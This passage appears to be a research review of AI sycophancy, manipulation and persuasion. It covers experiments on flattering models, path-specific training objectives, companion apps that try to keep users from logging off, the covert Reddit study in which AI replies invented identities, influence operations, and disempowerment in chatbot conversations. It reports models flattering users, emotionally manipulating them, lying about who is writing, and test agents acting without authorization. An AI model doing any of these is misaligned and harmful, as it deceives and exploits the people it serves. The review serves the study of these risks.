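Many models are sycophantic even without a faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

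Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment with imagined disputes, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't reduce its influence.

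These results don't show whether people would have been better off without any advice, because the comparison was with an AI that disapproved of their behaviour. That AI's criticism could have made people more apologetic, which would explain part of the gap.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who got advice from an AI with people who got none. Their 1,500 participants made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. The AI brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no advice, even though it gave 63% more arguments for the side each person leaned toward than against it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the AI would push those choices further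 apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts that come with it. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic than usual, the two groups converged less, but they didn't end up further apart than people who got no advice. People who rarely used AI also converged less, perhaps because they hadn't learned to discount the flattery.

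*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) supports part of this explanation with a simulation of perfectly rational users who talk to a chatbot that favours what they already believe. Simulated users who suspected sycophancy became convinced of something false much less often than those who didn't, but suspicion didn't protect them completely.

The findings of the two experiments can both be right because the AI had different information in each task. In the investment task, an AI that leans towards the user's view can still supply a useful calculation. In a quarrel, it has heard only one side, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's view. Sycophancy is probably most harmful when the user is the AI's only source of facts. Even without a quarrel, agreement can give people unearned confidence.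 In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot while trying to discover a rule. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer.

Training an AI on people's approval should reduce flattery if people dislike it, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to, not because its advice was better. In a separate three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic AI were slightly less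 satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

These findings are compatible if most people like some agreement but not an unlimited amount. Training on average approval would then make a model more sycophantic than a neutral adviser, but not to the point of constant praise. Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 other models. But a model that adapts to each user could still constantly praise the few people who reward it for doing so.

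### Removing the reward for changing people

A company could try to train a recommender without rewarding it for changing people's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model would predict whether the user, as they were before seeing any recommendations, would click on each post. The recommender would then earn nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it would still earn reward by finding posts that suit them.

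Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A path-specific objective rewards a system for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. The developer calculates the reward using the value that the delicate part would naturally have had. This can be its starting value, a forecast based on how it usually changes, or the result of simulating a default system that the developer trusts.

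Suppose Maria's fear is the delicate part and she would naturally be calm. The company scores both messages using the "calm" column of the table of purchase chances. The explanation scores 20% and the frightening message 10%, so training now favours the explanation.

The method doesn't stop a system from exploiting a fear it didn't create. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short cut. An ordinary robot pushes the person in, while a robot with a path-specific objective takes the long way round. If the person has already fallen in, however, the second robot takes the short cut too. Similarly, if news reports have already made Maria afraid of missing out, the company has to use the other column. The adviser would then go back to stirring up her fear, because the frightening message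 scores 50% there and the explanation 45%.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation of a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the change in users' tastes without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15% to the training time. Tastes still drifted, because even random recommendations changed them a little, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing people the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the system's side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is hard to prove.

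A more basic objection is that nobody knows which changes are natural or welcome. Before training can begin, the developer has to decide how Maria would have changed without the adviser, which is the same difficulty Carroll and colleagues had in choosing a baseline for harm. Developers would also have to measure her fears and beliefs, which is hard to do.

Deciding what to protect is just as difficult. If the company protects only Maria's fear, the adviser can still earn reward by lying to her that the risky fund has a 40% chance of a gain. If the company also protects her beliefs, the adviser earns nothing for that lie, but it also earns nothing for showing her sound new evidence that would rightly change her mind. Some people also want an AI to change them. If someone asks an AI coach for help with a fear of flying, a system that earns no reward for reducing that fear would serve them badly.

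People's preferences can change too, so the same result may look good or bad depending on when they judge it. Suppose a year with the adviser turns Maria from a cautious investor into one who enjoys risk, and she now approves of everything it did. If her new preferences count, the adviser can earn approval by changing her, but if only her old ones count, it will hold her to a caution she may have had good reasons to give up. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. All of them either risk allowing undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

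## Does a lasting relationship with an AI make people easier to influence?

People become attached to AI systems they talk to every day, but researchers have yet to show that this attachment makes them easier to persuade. Most persuasion experiments have given people a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, while users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, may talk to the same one for months.

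Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that about a third had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year. Far more had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT for this than companion apps.

### How a relationship could add to influence

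Suppose Maria has talked to her adviser every evening for a year. Several things could now make her easier to influence:

- **Trust:** she has come to rely on its advice and no longer checks it.
- **Disclosure:** she has told it about her debts and her fear of a poor retirement, so it can choose arguments that suit her.
- **Attachment:** she would feel bad about disappointing it or losing it.
- **Repetition:** it has had hundreds of chances to bring up the risky fund.

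Repetition could matter even if each attempt is weak. If every conversation had a 1% chance of getting Maria to buy the risky fund, the chance that at least one of 100 conversations succeeded would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The true figure would probably be lower, because someone who has refused 50 times is likely to be hard to persuade.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that intimate knowledge of users and their emotional attachment could make companions more persuasive than ordinary chatbots. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. Researchers have tested parts of the argument that involve trust, disclosure and repetition. They have also measured attachment, but mostly without testing how it affects persuasion.

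### Trust and disclosure

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a record of being right makes an AI more persuasive. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions, mostly about science and logic, with GPT-4.5. For each student, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the AI always argued against the student's own answer.

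On the final question, the AI persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 61% of those it had misled every time. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the final question was chosen to be one that each student was unsure about.

The AI's record mattered only when people found out about it. Without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Trust also tended to start high and fall after errors, instead of building up slowly. Maria rarely learns whether a forecast was sound, so a year of bad advice might do little to make her more cautious. But conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute, so it tested the effect of a track record rather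 than a relationship.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants gradually felt closer to the AI, told it more about themselves and became more willing to take its advice. The changes were small, and the study had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so something else that changed during the week could have contributed.

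People shared personal details faster with a version of the AI that remembered earlier conversations than with one that didn't, but they felt no closer to it. In a final task, they also accepted more plausible suggestions from the version with memory, but not more impossible ones. The result for plausible suggestions was exploratory and needs repeating, especially since personal information added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments.

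### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial of attachment. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction:

steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the steering. At λ = 1, the open model Llama-3.1-70B was warm and sociable, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Relationship-seeking behaviour included humour, simulated emotion and claims by the model to have had its own experiences. When a user asked the model to change its manner, steering kept that manner more stable than written instructions did.

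The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered previous conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

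The table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) and the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), in points on 0 to 100 scales.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
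| Wanting to consult it, or acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The appeal of relationship-seeking models faded: they were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only four points more in the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking models, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less.

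The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking models increased this share by about four percentage points, or one additional case for every 23 people. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, the increase was about nine points, or one for every 11 people. The classification is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis of dependence, because it depends only on the direction of each person's trend, not its size.

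At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them spend extra time saying goodbye. In all, 44% did so, and their odds were about twice those of people who had met the AI only once. Part of this may be politeness, because relationship-seeking models did not clearly get more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones.

Engagement and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical 2025 model behaved as if λ were about 0.3, and that models were becoming more relationship-seeking. Companies that train on users' first impressions would overestimate how much they will like relationship-seeking behaviour after a month. Steering a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, so flattery may explain some of the attachment.

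After a month, the relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. They slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues suspect that this group missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed, since their emotional health was similar to that of people who had only one session.

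### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some companion apps use the appearance of a relationship to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps replied when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion before sending a prepared farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers checked each reply for manipulation.

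The study found manipulative tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, used none, so a companion doesn't need such tactics to function. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive reply may have suited the role. A model could also have learned such replies from fiction or rewards for engagement. The 37.4% figure also doesn't measure how often real users encounter these tactics, because people said goodbye in only about 12% to 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined.

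To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
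|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time spent was about sixfold, or less than a minute and a half.

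Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither effect. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. The hint kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, so a company that watched only for complaints would have little reason to remove it.

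De Freitas and colleagues also found no difference between the hint's effect after five minutes of conversation and after 15. The tactic evidently works without a relationship. A ten-minute difference can't show whether a year of attachment would strengthen the tactic, particularly its appeals to guilt.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

Companion chatbots can also ease loneliness, which is a substantial benefit for someone with nobody to talk to. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which talking to a companion chatbot made people less lonely because they felt heard. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether models encourage extreme dependence, cites a study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

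Longer trials are less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. These results and the earlier ones could both hold if companions give short-term relief that doesn't accumulate, or if they help lonely people but make little difference to the average participant.

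Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intensive or intimate use reported slightly lower wellbeing, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with other people in person. But the study didn't assign anyone to use the app, and it measured later use, human contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends.

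If chatbots do displace human contact, they could gain influence because people would have fewer other sources of advice. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, most participants ended up less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If Maria stopped discussing money with her sister, for example, she would be less likely to hear about a problem with the risky fund.

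### Lawsuits and official inquiries

The most serious claims of harm come from lawsuits, and courts have so far tested few of them. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI, alleging that her son had become dependent on its chatbots before he killed himself. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling didn't establish that a chatbot caused his death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI was bankrupt by October, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble with its revenue. The settlement and bankruptcy don't establish that the company was at fault.

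Many of the newer cases concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and the claims in them are still allegations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, families are now trying to establish in a San Francisco court that OpenAI is legally responsible.

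In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they profit from engagement. The orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million that year over its handling of personal data and lack of age checks, not for manipulation.

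A verdict in a family's favor would settle who was responsible in that one case, but it would not show how much attachment adds to an AI's influence, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the attachment.

### Does attachment add to persuasion?

The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is the closest test of repeated influence by a familiar AI. Its 3,160 participants first used an assistant for four weeks, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The assistant then covertly argued about a universal basic income for eight weeks, which had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study.

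One reason is that the assistant had few natural chances to bring up the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade. But participants whose usual topics gave it more chances had over twice as many persuasive conversations, and their views changed no more than other participants' did. Those who had trusted the assistant beforehand seemed to change their views more than those who had not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

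These results suggest that a familiar assistant can't change many minds through occasional remarks. They don't show whether a familiar assistant is more persuasive when it argues at length, because participants had the openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot inside the survey. The participants were also using a general-purpose assistant, and probably few felt as attached to it as some people do to a companion chatbot.

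A friendly manner alone does not make people easier to influence. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither warmth nor the use of personal context significantly affected people's trust in an assistant. Either one alone made the assistant less persuasive, and the two together made it no more persuasive than an assistant with neither.

In a direct test, people would spend a month with either a relationship-seeking or a relationship-avoiding AI, which would then try to persuade them with the same argument. A third group would hear that argument from an AI they had never met. If attachment matters, the relationship-seeking AI should persuade people more than the other two, and the difference should be larger than on the first day. Kirk and colleagues have already collected some of the necessary data. Every week, their participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI and talked about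 giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the researchers reserved those results for a separate paper.

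## How much AI persuasion and manipulation is seen outside experiments?

Observers have documented many attempts to influence people with AI outside experiments, but little evidence of large effects on politics. The most striking success came from a covert test on an internet forum, and the clearest signs of harm come from conversations in which people asked an AI for advice. Most of this evidence lacks a control group, so it may show how many messages an operation sent or how many people saw them, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

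### The covert experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply persuades them, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

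1. A model selected posts that an AI could answer without knowing about recent events.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The first saw only the post. The second also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third was a model that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.
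3. The AI wrote 16 different replies.
4. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament.
5. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply, typically about 15 minutes later.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
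| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personal details made no clear difference, which agrees with the small effect of personalisation in political experiments.

The comparison with human users is less reliable. The researchers randomised posts among the three versions of the AI, but not between the AI and people, so human users may have answered harder posts or put in less effort. The results also exclude posts that were later deleted, which leaves 478 of the 1,061. If the three groups were equal in size, about 70 of the replies to those 478 posts earned a delta. Counting every reply to a deleted post as a failure would give 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. But users give up nothing by awarding a delta, and the draft reports no follow-up to see whether the new opinions lasted.

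The AI also lied about who was writing, using accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. In 42.9% of them, the AI falsely claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. Appeals to personal experience appeared in 64.7% of the comments, and appeals to formal credentials in only 3.9%.

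This is evidence of what the AI tends to do. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't, so nobody knows how much the invented identities contributed to the AI's success.

The researchers told the moderators that the setting was ethical because the forum's users ask for arguments against their views. But those users hadn't agreed to be given invented testimony. A reader can evaluate an argument about policing without knowing who wrote it, but a trauma counsellor's experience is evidence only if the counsellor exists. The lies therefore did process harm even to readers who ended up with better opinions.

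According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university gave a different account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

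The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers then decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

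AI tests can also affect outsiders without anyone planning it. In an August 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, agents under test took unauthorized action toward real people.

### Influence campaigns and scams

OpenAI regularly reports on covert political campaigns that use ChatGPT and rates them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that none of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

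More recent campaigns have been more elaborate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed expert institute in Israel, with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that debate, so outside confirmation would be useful.

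In October 2026 OpenAI reported a Category 5 influence operation for the first time, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Russian operators had secretly run a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The case shows that covert campaigns using AI can spread widely. Tadepalli's essay, published more than five weeks later, doesn't mention it.

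However, it is weak evidence that the AI itself was persuasive. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the centre's published work seems to have come largely from local employees who did honest research and didn't know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT did help to produce fake leaked documents. The operators also told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had a reason to exaggerate because they were reporting on their own work.

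The second campaign in the same announcement came from Iran. It used seven fake Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The number of articles measures the campaign's access to publishers, but not how many people read or believed the articles.

A campaign might also work even if none of its messages is persuasive on its own. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan argue that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI-written content, because many accounts repeating the same view can make it look popular. Most persuasion experiments test one conversation at a time, so they would miss this effect. Tadepalli describes a possible example in which hundreds of fake accounts argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind,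 but offers no measurement.

The evidence on scams has a similar gap. Hinds and colleagues note that AI developers have found people using their models to write and distribute scam material, and that people struggle to recognise AI-written phishing messages. Neither finding shows how many more people have fallen for scams because of AI. That number is hard to estimate because criminals ran the same kinds of scam before AI, and victims seldom know whether AI wrote the message.

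### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, according to Tadepalli, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. Republicans did badly in the election, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. He adds that the campaigns acknowledged the advertisements weren't very effective.

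The election result rules out a very large effect, but not a modest one. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error would hide a gain of half a point. The polls would also already reflect any change of opinion that happened before the interviews.

Using these advertisements to test the laboratory findings has a more basic problem. In experiments, the AI's advantage came from conversation and from making many factual claims, but viewers can't question an advertisement made with AI, and it has room for only a few claims.

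A few campaigns tried something closer to the experiments, with chatbots that canvassed voters by text message. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, 170 would reply and 17 to 34 would stay that long. The average effect of such a campaign is:

average effect on everyone targeted = share who take part × average effect on those people

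Even if the 1.7% who replied all moved ten points, a typical result in an experiment, the average change across all 10,000 people would be 0.17 points (0.017 × 10). A chatbot that is very persuasive in conversation can therefore have almost no effect on an electorate if few people reply to it.

### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

People who want advice go to a chatbot themselves, so it doesn't have to find an audience as a campaign does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

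A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret.

| Type of distortion | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
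|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI for moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. In some of them, people who had come to believe in a conspiracy ended relationships or confronted the supposed plotters. Others sent partners or relatives messages the AI had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

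The risk depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

When the AI distorted reality, it usually endorsed something the user already believed or claimed to know something it couldn't, such as what another person was thinking, and it rarely invented facts. Users mostly asked for this validation and then built on it. The problem is therefore closer to sycophancy than to the hidden goals of Maria's adviser. The user can still suffer outcome harm, even though nobody set out to persuade her.

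Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. The true number could be much lower if the classifier had even a low error rate, as a reader objected in a comment on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, Anthropic's announcement of the study. A rate of 0.076% is 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors.

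In the study's validation, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement. Some cases also go uncounted, because the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, and the differences between topics are probably more reliable than any single figure.

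In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret, but not when they had adopted a false belief. Training an AI on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people who don't realize they were misled.

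### Why laboratory persuasion may not carry over

Tadepalli and two other writers argue that AI's success at persuading people in experiments hasn't led to large influence outside them. Tadepalli limits this claim to political and social media persuasion, so the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied don't refute it.

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a cheaper chatbot doesn't reduce. Saving roughly a quarter to a half of its costs gives a campaign a useful but not overwhelming advantage.

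The people in experiments also differ from ordinary voters. Researchers pay them to take part, and Tadepalli suspects that those who volunteer don't hold their views very strongly. Participants give a long conversation their full attention and trust the AI as a source by default, while a canvasser may get only a few seconds with a voter.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, places AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beats experts, but Linch is judging a much broader set of skills. These include building relationships, holding attention and persuading large audiences, which a single text conversation barely tests.

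The experiments suggest that AI persuasion is further limited because most of its effect fades within months and opponents can use AI to argue back. If both sides in an election have similar tools, the effects may largely cancel out, although a side with much more money or access could still gain.

### Reasons to doubt the reassurance

Successful covert influence may leave little evidence. The researchers who posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView reported that no user raised the suspicion that AI was writing them during the four-month experiment. The moderators found out because the researchers told them, which operators who wanted to stay hidden would not have done. OpenAI can investigate only the use of its own models, and the operations it catches may be unusually careless. We therefore can't infer much from the list of known campaigns. Very large effects are less likely to go unnoticed,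 because a big shift in opinion should show up in polls or votes even if nobody can identify its cause.

Campaigns may also have been slow to adopt the most effective methods. Hackenburg and colleagues released their comparison with experts in June 2026, less than five months before the midterms, and most of the known AI spending went on advertisements. The 2026 result is weak evidence of what campaigns could do with several years of practice. But better conversations won't help campaigns much unless they also get more than 1.7% of voters to reply.

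Because of ethics rules, AI may seem less persuasive in experiments than it would be if someone unscrupulous used it. Linch points out that OpenAI's paid raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the Zurich accounts reached about the 98th percentile in live Reddit discussions. He thinks the accounts' invented identities helped make the experiment realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie.

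This comparison is suggestive, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI asked raters to judge the quality of arguments, while the forum's users decided whether a reply had changed their minds. The Zurich researchers also used several models and posted the best of 16 drafts. Lies are not always an advantage, since other experiments found that false claims persuade no better than true ones. But those experiments tested invented facts, and a false personal history might work differently.

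### Observations that could settle the dispute

The two sides could be right about different parts of the process. Voters who reply to a campaign's chatbot should change their views about as much as people in experiments if attention is the main limit, but much less if laboratory conditions inflate the effect. A campaign could test this by randomly assigning the voters who reply to talk with either a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, then measuring their views a month later in a survey that appears unrelated.

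The first result would mean that AI's influence could grow quickly if people started talking about politics with the assistants they already use. It would also explain why text-message canvassing failed without casting doubt on the experiments. The second result would be evidence that the experiments are a poor guide to real persuasion.

To measure the total effect on an election, the campaign would also have to leave some voters uncontacted and compare them with everyone it messaged, including those who ignored the messages. If opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the trial would need about 490,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.17 points. Existing election data are therefore much better at ruling out a large effect than a small one.

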